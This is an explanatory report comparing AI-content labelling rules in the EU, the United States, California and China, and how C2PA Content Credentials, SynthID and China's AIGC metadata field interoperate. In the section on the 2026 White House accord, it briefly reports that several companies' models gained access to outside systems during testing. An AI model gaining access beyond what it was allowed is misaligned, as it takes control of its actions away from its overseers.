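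A single layer is enough for a product that keeps its output inside a closed environment, and for free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, which cannot carry metadata. Signatories may also replace the two layers with another technique if they can prove to the authorities that it performs at least as well.

Free-form text needs a watermark if it is longer than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), or roughly 150 English words. The Code's drafters chose this threshold because current techniques can mark passages of that length with basic reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall. This is a modest standard, since the paraphrasing attacks that NIST described worked on longer passages. The Code lists paraphrasing among the ordinary alterations that marks should withstand, but only as far as technically feasible.

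*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark text from its Claude models, and that experts rejected some users' concern that watermarking would make AI writing worse.

Signatories must also give people a free way to check for the marks, by publishing a specification, releasing software or running an online service. If running the detector is expensive, a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free and unlimited access. For watermarks in free-form text, a signatory may restrict the detector to experts such as these, since an unreliable result could mislead the general public. An online detector may not keep what people upload.

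If a user edits a marked picture with a signatory's system, the system must preserve the existing metadata where technically feasible, provided the metadata follows an open standard. The company's terms must forbid users from deliberately removing or tampering with the metadata, with exceptions for legitimate work such as security research. Signatories also promise not to sell or advertise tools designed to defeat the marks.

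Signatories to the Code must test their marks against compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and deliberate attacks. The Code does not set a maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may use their own benchmarks, subject to review by the authorities.

### Four ways to connect the detectors

If the ferry picture reaches the editor without its metadata, she may have to try one company's watermark detector after another. Signed metadata already has an interoperable standard. Watermarks do not, so the Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of four solutions:

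1. A public, industry-standard interface through which her software can send the picture to the relevant detectors and interpret their answers.
2. A "signpost" in the picture, or a similar mechanism, that anyone can read and that indicates which detector to use.
3. A shared detector that recognises the output of every company in a consortium, which any other signatory can join.
4. Some other method that makes signatories' systems comparably interoperable.

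A signpost would save someone checking a picture the most work, but it could be removed. The watermark itself might survive, but the person would then have to try each detector. A common interface does not depend on an extra mark in the picture, though it may generate many queries. Under the Code, companies that choose the interface must therefore read a signpost first where one exists. Whichever option they choose must not weaken the other watermarks or create new opportunities for misuse.

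Signatories may choose different solutions. If one uses signposts and another joins a consortium, the editor's software may have to support both. The February 2027 deadline comes from the Code, not the Act. A company that has not signed must still meet the Act's general interoperability requirement, but Orrick reports that the guidelines let providers rely on their own detection methods for a limited time, until public industry standards exist. The first connections are therefore likely to be partial and among signatories. Foreign companies can take part, since the Code is open to any provider that operates or plans to operate in the EU.

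### How the Code changed between drafts

The code of practice went through two drafts, published in December 2025 and March 2026, before the final text in June. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) compares the final version with both drafts. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the March wording.

| Subject | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
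|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Several, with the details left open | Signed metadata and a watermark, plus a publicly readable watermark on images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark; a public signpost is one of four interoperability options |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Required "where necessary" | Optional | Optional |
| Visible labels | Two compulsory categories and an interim icon | General design rules and an early version of a voluntary EU label | Design rules and three optional icons |

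The December draft would have required deployers to label every deepfake as either "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The second category was very broad: it included beauty filters, and Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) mentions seemingly small alterations such as a colour adjustment that changes someone's skin tone. The final Code drops the duty to choose between the two categories and only encourages deployers to say whether AI generated or modified the content.

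The final text loosens the public watermark requirement more than any other rule for providers. The March version made the watermark compulsory and would have required it to name the provider's detector, so all signatories would have directed people to their detectors in the same way. The final text gives providers more freedom and makes the system less uniform, but it also adds a firm date.

Other changes were smaller. The March draft exempted "very short text" without defining it, and the final version set the limit at 200 tokens. The final version also introduced the fee for heavy users of small providers' detectors. The March draft required publicly available detectors to run locally or on servers in the EU. Freshfields still lists that requirement, but the final text instead requires detectors to comply with EU data protection law, including the rules on sending personal data abroad.

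Civil society groups wanted some provisions tightened. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that the second draft of the Code acknowledged privacy concerns about watermarks and logging but not about signed metadata, the most widely applicable technique. Under the final Code, signatories who add richer metadata are to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

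### Will the labels confuse people?

Industry critics object that labels will multiply until people no longer know what they mean. If each company designs its own label, a viewer might see a sparkle on one site, small print on another and a coloured border on a third. If every minor edit is labelled too, people may stop noticing the labels.

The Code sets a minimum of uniformity by requiring any visible label to have the capital letters "AI" as its main element, or the equivalent abbreviation where national law rules out English. The AI Office also offers three free icons. One reads "AI GENERATED", another "AI MODIFIED", and the third only "AI", so that a deployer can add its own explanation or an interactive layer. Audio without a screen needs a short spoken disclaimer. The Commission's drafters tested the icons with users in several member states, who noticed and understood the versions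 with an explicit word such as "modified" significantly better.

This addresses the worry about competing designs better than the worry about too many labels. The icons are optional, and equivalent labels can differ in colour, size and typeface, but a viewer who has learned to recognise "AI" should cope with that variety. The tests examined whether people notice and understand a label, not whether they still pay attention after seeing hundreds. The exemptions do more to limit the number of labels, since standard editing needs no mark and realistic content needs a visible notice only if it meets the deepfake test. Machine-readable marks add no clutter because viewers don't see them.

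### Who is liable, and what platforms must do

Under the AI Act, the company that offers the generator is responsible only for the machine-readable mark, and the professional user, or "deployer", is responsible for the visible notice. If an employee of an advertising agency makes a deepfake for a client, the agency is the deployer and bears the liability. China makes the company that offers the generator responsible for the AIGC field and, where the output might mislead, for the visible label.

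Chinese and EU rules differ more sharply for private individuals. Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a Chinese platform must declare it, whereas the AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who posts the burning ferry as a prank does not breach Article 50, even if thousands of people believe it, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a deployer. National laws can also apply to individuals. In France, according to DLA Piper, it is an offence to spread AI-generated images or words of an identifiable person without consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or disclosed.

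Unlike China's rules, the AI Act does not require a platform that only hosts other people's content to check uploads or show viewers a notice. The guidelines confirm that such a platform is not a deployer and does not become one by adding a label, which removes one possible legal objection to labelling. The Code encourages platforms to preserve metadata and offer labelling tools to uploaders. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create, and lists prominent marks on deepfakes among the measures they can take. Labelling remains voluntary for other platforms. They could receive the prankster's ferry picture with valid signed metadata and an intact watermark, and still show it without a notice.

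## What has the United States done without a federal labelling law?

No federal law in the United States requires a company to label AI-generated media. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies promised the White House that they would develop marks for AI-generated images and sound. A presidential order had federal agencies working on standards until the next president revoked it. Since August 2026, California has required large AI providers to mark what their systems make, and it can seek penalties from those that don't.

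### The 2023 pledge

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), released that day, called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The image-generation company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI never joined.

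Labelling is the fifth of eight commitments in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Signatories agreed to develop "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems" for audio and visual content. The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. They also agreed to each offer a tool for checking whether their own system had made a particular file, and to work with other companies and standards bodies on a common technical framework.

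The pledge did not cover text. DW's *White House says tech giants agrees to watermark content* reported that it did, but the official DW quoted mentioned only audio and visual content. The pledge also excluded anything that people could readily distinguish from reality, and voices designed to be recognisable as AI, such as an assistant's default voice. A signatory would have to mark a photorealistic picture of the burning ferry but not a cartoon of it, whereas the EU's AI Act requires a mark on both.

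The September text also set no deadline. It covered only models more powerful than each company's best existing model, and only systems introduced after the company had developed its watermarking system. A company that was slow to develop a watermark could therefore keep releasing unmarked generators without clearly breaking its promise. The phrase "and/or" let each company choose its technique. If one adopted signed metadata and another a private watermark, both would have kept the promise, even if neither company's tool could read the other's mark.

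The pledge did not specify who would hold the companies accountable, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise might count as deception, but it would be hard to build a case on a promise with no date and so many exclusions.

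The signatories said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. They did not say whether a state or foreign law would count. Now that California and the EU both require marks, a company could plausibly argue that the commitments have lapsed.

### Executive Order 14110 and the NIST report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.5, on synthetic content, set tasks for federal agencies but imposed no labelling duty on companies. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways of authenticating, labelling and detecting content, then 180 days to write guidance based on the report. Within another 180 days, the Office of Management and Budget was to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they published. Under the order, the council that writes federal purchasing rules was also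 to consider amending them to reflect the guidance.

This was an indirect way to create a standard. If agencies signed their own photographs and videos, the public could check some official content, and companies that sold to the government would have a reason to support the same tools. The White House said at the time that it hoped to set an example for companies and other governments.

The main public result was the report AI 100-4, which the Commerce Department's NIST published in final form in November 2024. It surveys watermarks, metadata, detectors, and ways to stop AI systems from producing sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent. The report is not binding, and it compares techniques without prescribing a format, so a foreign engineer could not build a compatible tool from it alone. China's GB 45438-2025, by contrast, specifies the name and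 contents of each metadata entry.

The order's three stages would have taken 600 days in total, ending in June 2025. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NIST's report remained available, but the order no longer required anyone to turn it into government practice.

### Federal policy since January 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats synthetic media mainly as a problem for the courts. It recommends that NIST consider turning its work on evaluating deepfake detectors into a guideline and a voluntary benchmark, and that the Justice Department explore rules for judging whether digital evidence is authentic. It does not propose requiring AI companies to mark their output.

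Congress has legislated against one kind of harmful synthetic media. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. It does not set up a labelling system, and two bills that addressed labelling and provenance did not become law. The AI Labeling Act, introduced in 2023, would have required disclosures on AI-generated content. The COPIED Act, introduced in 2024, would have had NIST develop provenance standards and would have restricted the removal of provenance information.

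The latest White House pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", does not mention labels. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). All of the companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. The pledge sets out four layers of oversight for each company: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The risks it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026).

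The omission probably reflects a shift in the White House's concerns from fake media to safety failures more than a decision against labelling. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had gained access to outside systems during testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures.

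Like the 2023 pledge, the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The White House obtained these deadlines about two months after the signing, without a statute. It obtained no deadline for watermarks in 2023, which suggests that labelling lacked political priority as well as legal force.

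The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They could discuss provenance at these meetings, but Adobe, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which all made the 2023 promise on labelling, have not signed the agreement.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's legislature passed the state's AI Transparency Act, known as SB 942, in August 2024. A second bill, AB 853, postponed its start from January to August 2026 and extended it to platforms and device makers. The governor signed that bill on 13 October 2025, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The Act is now in operation. Its duties begin in stages:

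| Start date | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio; offer users a visible label; provide a free detection tool |
| 1 January 2027 | Online platforms with more than two million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, show it to users and avoid stripping it |
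| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that omits the required marks |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders newly produced for sale in California | Let users record a photograph's or recording's origin in a hidden mark |

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the Act applies to systems that are publicly accessible in California and exceed the user threshold. A Chinese video generator that meets both conditions therefore has the same duties as an American one. The Act does not cover providers below the threshold or providers of systems that generate only text.

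The Act calls the visible label a "manifest disclosure" and the hidden mark a "latent disclosure". The provider must offer the visible label, but the user decides whether to include it. Someone who wants people to believe the ferry fire is real will decline. The hidden mark does not depend on the user's choice. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, it must convey the provider's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time and date, and a unique identifier, directly or through a link to a permanent website. It must also be extremely difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible.

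The detection tool lets anyone upload a file or give its web address to find out whether that provider's system made or altered it. Other software must be able to query the tool, so the editor with the ferry picture could check several companies' detectors from one program. But each tool only has to recognise its own company's output. Under the Act, the tool must not reveal personal information from the file's provenance data.

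Providers who license their systems to other companies must require them by contract to keep the marking function. If a provider discovers that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Providers pay $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so the penalty for a fault lasting 30 days would be $150,000, much smaller than the EU's maximum fines. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers enforce the Act, and private individuals cannot sue under it.

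From January 2027, California's rules for platforms will be closer to China's than to the EU's. Large social media sites, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines will have to check for provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body", in the words of BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) says that users must be able to view or download the data. Unlike China, California will not require platforms to ask uploaders for a declaration or to label a file as "suspected" when the data is missing.

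The National Law Review reports that California chose AB 853's new start date, 2 August 2026, to match the start of the EU's transparency rules. This small act of alignment went further than two governments happening to write similar laws. The EU did not have to agree to anything, however, and it later delayed part of its own rules.

### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws, a power known as preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove that provision.

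In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. Commerce was to include laws that might force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This could cover a labelling law, depending on how one reads the amendment. The order also sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration opposed.

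An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Only Congress or a court could remove California's duties without the state's agreement. Duball described Congress in September 2026 as still at an impasse while states continued to legislate. The threat may still affect how much companies invest in compliance, particularly with the platform and camera rules that have not yet taken effect.

### The First Amendment limit

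The First Amendment protects people from government restrictions on what they say and, in many cases, from government orders to say something. Labelling laws can be challenged on both grounds, because banning unlabelled deepfakes restricts speech and requiring a label compels it.

California has already lost a court case over its labelling rules for election content. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. The state then enacted AB 2839, which prohibited certain deceptive election content and allowed parody only with a disclaimer. On a video, the disclaimer had to be at least as large as the largest other text, and Kohls argued that it would fill his whole screen. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law,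 AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. He based the AB 2655 ruling on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

These rulings do not settle whether California can require a hidden mark in every AI-generated image. The election laws singled out political speech, which receives the strongest protection, and the court had to consider a disclaimer that could ruin a joke. The AI Transparency Act applies regardless of an image's subject or message. It lets users decide whether to add a visible label, and viewers normally cannot see the hidden mark.

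A company challenging the Act would probably argue that the state is still forcing it to speak. Courts usually examine compelled speech strictly, but the Supreme Court allowed an exception in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements. The government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and does not impose an undue burden. The Court limited that exception in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against California's compulsory notices for pregnancy centres. One notice advertised state services including abortion, which the Court considered a controversial topic. The Court found another notice too burdensome, partly because of the space it would take up in advertisements.

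The name of an AI system and the time it made a file look like uncontroversial facts. Whether the label "AI-generated" is also uncontroversial may depend on the picture. A photographer who used AI to remove a lamp post could object that the label makes viewers distrust an otherwise accurate photograph. Lawyers also disagree about how far *Zauderer* applies outside advertising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a Californian law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. But those reports, unlike a time stamp, required companies to state their positions on contested subjects.

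Supporters of disclosure rules can answer that labels restrict speech less than bans do. A labelled parody stays online with its message intact, and the audience has one more fact to judge it by. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Citizens United* (2010), when it struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, rules that made political advertisers identify themselves. The argument is strongest for a brief label or a hidden mark, and weaker where the label dominates the work or the law punishes people for failing to label satire.

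California's upcoming rules for platforms may be harder to defend than its rules for AI providers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as expression. Platforms could argue that a compulsory notice interferes with that expression, and they may also raise Section 230. The state could reply that AB 853 only requires platforms to pass on facts already in the file, without dictating which posts they carry or promote.

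### Who could bind American companies to a shared standard?

A Chinese official who wanted American companies to recognise the AIGC field would have no single office to approach, because no American agency has a mandate comparable to that of the Cyberspace Administration of China.

The president can negotiate with foreign governments and seek promises from company executives, but those promises cannot create a general legal duty to label synthetic media. He has more control over what federal agencies publish and buy. A future administration could revive the part of Biden's order covering this and specify a label format that foreign tools could also read, though the next administration could cancel the instruction just as quickly.

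Congress could pass a binding law, or the Senate could approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, though a treaty would probably also need a statute to impose duties on companies. Either would have to satisfy the First Amendment. A law or treaty would be the most durable option, but it is the least likely in the near term because Congress has not passed even a domestic labelling law.

California can bind the companies, many of which have their headquarters there, but it cannot conduct foreign policy. The Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent for compacts with foreign powers. But California has signed non-binding climate agreements with Chinese government bodies, and it linked its carbon market with Quebec's so that companies could use permits from either. The first Trump administration sued over the Quebec link, and a federal court ruled for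 California in 2020. A similar link between labelling systems is conceivable, although a link with China would face much more political opposition than one with a Canadian province.

The wording of AB 853 allows a less obvious way to coordinate with China. The law does not name a format, so the specifications that platforms must recognise can change as industry practice does. C2PA's signed metadata is the obvious candidate today. If an established standards body adopted a specification that could also carry the information in China's AIGC field, and companies used it widely, Californian platforms might have to read it without any new statute or diplomatic agreement. The decision would rest largely with engineers and their employers, who could not promise Beijing anything on behalf of the United States.

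## Can a label made under one regime be read under another?

A tool built only for Content Credentials or only for China's AIGC field cannot read the other format. Both formats are public, so a programmer could write one tool that reads both, and a single JPEG can hold both. Keeping Content Credentials valid is harder, because China's rules require platforms there to edit the file's metadata, which usually invalidates the credentials. A watermark such as SynthID can survive that edit, but a foreign platform can check for it only if the watermark's owner allows it.

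### How Content Credentials work

Suppose an invented American company, ExampleGen, runs the generator that made the picture of the burning ferry. C2PA sets out how the company's software should record the picture's origin. Under version 2.3 of the specification, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The software writes a set of statements, called assertions. One might give the time of creation and the name of the program.
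2. It computes a hash of the file, skipping the space where the finished record will go, and stores the hash in another assertion. Altering a single byte of the part it hashed would produce a different result.
3. It lists all the assertions in a document called the claim, with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with the company's secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's holder. If possible, it also gets a time stamp from a separate time-stamping service.
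5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a "manifest" and puts the manifest in the file.

The editor's software repeats the calculations. If the file's hash matches, nobody has changed the hashed part since ExampleGen signed it. If the assertions match the hashes in the claim, nobody has changed the statements either. A manifest without a time stamp stops being valid when the certificate expires.

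Anyone can create a key and issue a certificate in ExampleGen's name, so the software also has to check who issued the certificate. C2PA keeps a trust list of authorities that issue certificates for hardware and software. If ExampleGen's certificate comes from one of them, the manifest counts as "trusted". Otherwise it can still be "valid", which means only that it is intact and correctly signed. Checking software may accept other authorities too, so a Chinese platform could trust a Chinese certificate authority without waiting for C2PA to list it.

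A trusted manifest can still contain a false statement. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that C2PA did not design the system to check facts or search content for traces of AI. The specification also lets a signer include information from elsewhere, such as text a user typed, without vouching for it.

The statement that AI made the picture is a value called the digital source type, which C2PA takes from a vocabulary maintained by IPTC. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives worked examples. Adapted to the ferry picture, with the source type's web address shortened to its last word, one of them would look like this:

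```json
{
  "action": "c2pa.created",
  "when": "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z",
  "softwareAgent": {"name": "ExampleGen", "version": "2.0"},
  "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
}
```

The value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means a trained model created the whole picture, while "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" means someone used AI to alter or extend existing material. An editing tool can also record the coordinates of the area it changed. If the person who erased two parked vehicles from a photograph to fake a fire hazard had used such a tool, a viewer's software could have drawn a box around the spot.

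When someone edits the ferry picture with a tool that supports Content Credentials, the tool writes a new manifest and normally keeps the old one inside it as an "ingredient". The file can so build up a history in which each company signs its own step.

### How SynthID works, and who may look for it

SynthID uses two neural networks for images, according to Google's 2025 paper on SynthID-Image. One makes faint changes to the pixels of a finished image, and the other is trained to recognise those changes even after the image has been cropped, resized or compressed. For text, SynthID uses a secret key to shift the model's choice among plausible next words. Its detector checks whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance.

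ExampleGen can publish the key for checking its signatures because nobody can use that key to forge a signature. But publishing a watermark detector would help attackers, so Google keeps SynthID's detector on its own servers. Google therefore decides who can check pictures, how many they can check, and on what terms.

According to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, Google extended SynthID image checks from the Gemini app to Google Search in May 2026 and planned to add them to Chrome. It was also closing a checking site that had not required registration, so users would need a Google account.

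That arrangement works better for an editor checking one suspicious picture than for a platform with millions of uploads, which would need an automated service and Google's agreement to use it. Platforms in mainland China face a further obstacle because the authorities there block Google's services.

### Google and OpenAI adopt the same marks

In May 2026, Google and OpenAI said they would each use both SynthID and Content Credentials. Google, which already used SynthID as standard in many of its AI services, extended Content Credentials to more of its products. OpenAI, which had been attaching Content Credentials for some time, added SynthID to images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. heise online reports that Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, also announced that they would adopt SynthID.

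Content Credentials carry more detail, but SynthID may survive a screenshot that removes them. Some companies link the two kinds of mark more closely. Since 2023, the watermarking company Digimarc has offered watermarks containing an identifier that software can use to look up a lost manifest in a database.

The combination also resembles the one in the EU's Article 50 Code, whose signatories commit to using signed metadata plus an imperceptible watermark. Google and OpenAI had a legal reason to converge, since the EU's marking duty was less than three months away. Their choice shows that even fierce competitors can adopt a common format when they sell in the same regulated market, though none of the four companies is Chinese.

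Even where providers used the same marks, the public had no single place to check them. According to heise online, users still had to upload a picture to several tools because many providers could read only their own marks. OpenAI planned a checking page that would at first recognise only OpenAI's content and add other providers later. A shared format makes a shared checking tool possible, but someone still has to build it and open it to others.

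### The two metadata formats compared

Content Credentials and the AIGC field both record that AI made a file and which company was responsible. They differ in how much else they record and in how a reader can tell whether the record is genuine.

| Information | Content Credentials | AIGC field |
|---|---|---|
| AI status | A source type that separates wholly AI-made content from content partly made or altered with AI | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly, 3 for suspected |
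| Maker | The program's name and often its version, plus the signer's certificate | The provider's name or code |
| Content number | A unique identifier for each version of the file | A number that the provider assigns |
| Distributor | No dedicated entry, though a platform can add its own manifest | The name or code of one platform, and its number for the content |
| Edit history | Earlier manifests and a list of actions | None |
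| Protection against tampering | Compulsory hashes and signature | Optional, by a method each company chooses |
| Who vouches for identity | A certificate authority that the checking software trusts | Nobody, unless the company adds a signature that others can verify |

The entries for AI status can't be matched one to one, because the source type describes how the content was made, while the Chinese Label value describes how sure the labeller is that AI was used. A wholly AI-generated ferry fire and a real ferry with AI flames added would have different source types but probably the same Label value, 1. The Chinese value for "suspected" has no counterpart among the source types for AI content, because C2PA statements are meant to come from a company that knows what its own software did.

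Content numbers are easier to convert. When China announced its rules in March 2025, IPTC said there was no recognised global system for numbering individual pieces of content, but that two of its own metadata entries, one for photographs and one for video, could hold such a number. C2PA also lets companies add custom entries to a manifest, so ExampleGen could include a Chinese-style content number without waiting for a new version of the specification.

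The distributor entries differ because the two systems have different purposes. Chinese regulators wanted to know which platform had handled a file, so they gave every label a space for one platform. C2PA began as a way to record how media is created and edited, so a platform that wants to appear in the record has to sign its own manifest. This takes more work but lets the record list several platforms in order.

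### A Chinese picture on a platform that reads only Content Credentials

Suppose the ferry picture comes from ExampleAI, the fictional Chinese provider. ExampleAI writes the AIGC field into the JPEG and puts a visible label in the corner. Someone then posts the file on a foreign platform that reads only Content Credentials.

A JPEG consists of segments, each with a marker for the type of data inside. The platform's software looks for a C2PA manifest in the segments marked APP11. ExampleAI's field is in a segment marked APP1, where the Chinese image guide puts it, according to Digital Policy Alert. The software may open that segment to read a caption, but it is not programmed to read an entry called AIGC. It reports that the picture has no Content Credentials, as it would for a photograph from an old camera.

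Without metadata, the platform therefore can't show viewers a notice unless it has another way of recognising AI content. EU law does not require a platform that merely hosts the picture to check any further. From January 2027, California's rules for large platforms may require more, but it is unclear whether "widely adopted specifications" includes a national standard that companies use widely in China.

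The words printed on the picture may work better than the metadata. Chinese rules allow ExampleAI's visible label to use the letters "AI", which the EU's Code also uses in its labels, and a viewer in Paris would probably understand them. If the label uses the Chinese term instead, most Parisians would not be able to read it.

### An American picture on a Chinese platform

Now suppose ExampleGen's ferry picture goes the other way, to a Chinese platform, with intact Content Credentials but no AIGC field. Any notice then depends on the uploader and the platform's own detector. If the uploader declares the picture as AI-generated, viewers see a notice that it may be AI-generated. If only the detector flags it, they see a notice that it is suspected to be AI-generated. Otherwise, they see no notice.

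The platform does not tell viewers in any of these cases that the picture is definitely AI-generated, even though the file contains a signed statement from the company that made it saying that it is. The platform would have shown the "confirmed" notice if the file had contained an unsigned AIGC field, which anyone could have typed.

Chinese rules may allow a better result than this platform's software delivers. The "confirmed" class depends on metadata stating that the content is AI-generated, and the standard defines a machine-readable label broadly, as one added to the file's data by technical means. A platform that could read Content Credentials might argue that ExampleGen's source type meets this definition. But the standard also prescribes a format for metadata labels, which ExampleGen did not follow. Even if a label must follow that format to count, the platform could reasonably treat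 ExampleGen's signed credentials as a trace of AI generation and show the "suspected" notice, the same notice it would show if only a detector had flagged the file.

If the platform shows a notice, it must also write its own AIGC field into the file, containing the platform's name and a content number. Adding this field to comply with Chinese rules can damage the American label.

### Can one file carry both records?

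When ExampleAI first creates a JPEG, it can include both records, since they go in different segments. It should write the AIGC field first and sign the Content Credentials afterwards, so that the hash covers the field. Software for either format can then read its own record and ignore the other.

GB 45438-2025 says that a file should retain only one copy of the metadata label. This probably means that a file should not contain two AIGC fields, but the standard's definition is broad enough that a cautious lawyer might ask whether Content Credentials count as a second label. Regulators could settle this with a clarification.

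The other detail matters if ExampleAI fills the optional security entry, ReservedCode1, with a hash of the entire file. Adding the Content Credentials changes the file, so the hash no longer matches. Updating ReservedCode1 would then change the metadata that the Content Credentials protect. ExampleAI can avoid this loop by computing the ReservedCode1 hash from the picture's pixels alone, or from the file without the space reserved for the C2PA manifest.

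#### What happens when a platform edits the AIGC field

When the picture is created, the field's ContentPropagator entry contains the provider's name, ExampleAI. When a Chinese platform, ExamplePlatform, receives the picture, it replaces that name with its own and enters a new content number. This changes the file's bytes without changing the pixels.

C2PA recommends that signers include ordinary metadata in the hash where possible, to protect it. If ExampleAI followed that advice, the file no longer matches the hash after the platform's edit. Checking software must then reject the manifest, even though the signature on the claim is still mathematically correct. The mismatch doesn't show whether the change was a routine entry required by law or an attempt to deceive. The same thing happens when a Chinese platform adds a new AIGC field to ExampleGen's picture.

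ExampleAI could try to prevent this by leaving some metadata out of the hash, which the specification permits. The provider's four AIGC entries come first and the platform's three come last, so ExampleAI could include the first four in the hash and exclude the last three. In principle, the platform could then fill in its details without changing the hash.

In practice the platform would have to edit the file carefully. In the simplest C2PA method, the gap in the hash has a fixed position and length. "ExamplePlatform" is six characters longer than "ExampleAI", so the rest of the file would move by six bytes and the hash would fail. C2PA also doesn't allow the gap to include the segment's length field. ExampleAI would therefore need to leave blank space after the entries, and the platform would need to use up exactly six bytes of it. Ordinary software that rewrites the whole metadata block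 would probably make the hash fail. For JPEGs, C2PA recommends a different method, which hashes the file segment by segment and can skip ranges of bytes or whole segments. This might give the platform more room, but skipping the whole segment would leave the provider's entries unprotected too.

An attacker can also write to any part of the file left out of the hash. C2PA makes the signer responsible for ensuring that nothing placed there could materially affect how people interpret the content. A false platform name might pass that test, since viewers do not normally see it. Leaving the Label value unprotected would be harder to justify, because an attacker could change "confirmed" to "suspected" and Chinese platforms might act on the change. Software that checks the file will also report that the signer left additional parts out of the hash.

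#### What signing again would solve

ExamplePlatform could instead finish its edit and then sign a new manifest that contains a hash of the edited file and keeps ExampleAI's original manifest as an ingredient. The editor's software could verify that nobody had changed the file since it left the platform.

The platform would need to write a full manifest. C2PA's guidance describes a shorter kind, the update manifest, as suitable when the record changes but the content does not. An update manifest would not work for changing a platform's name, because it is not allowed to contain a new hash of the file. The checking software would go back to the original hash, which covers the old AIGC entries, and would find the same mismatch.

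A new signature lets the file pass integrity checks again, but the editor must now rely partly on the platform. She can still verify ExampleAI's signature on its original statements, but she cannot check ExampleAI's hash without the original file. She has to rely on the platform's record that the hash matched when the picture arrived. If the platform had swapped in another picture before signing, its new manifest would still be internally consistent. The platform also needs a certificate that foreign software trusts, or the new manifest will count only as "valid".

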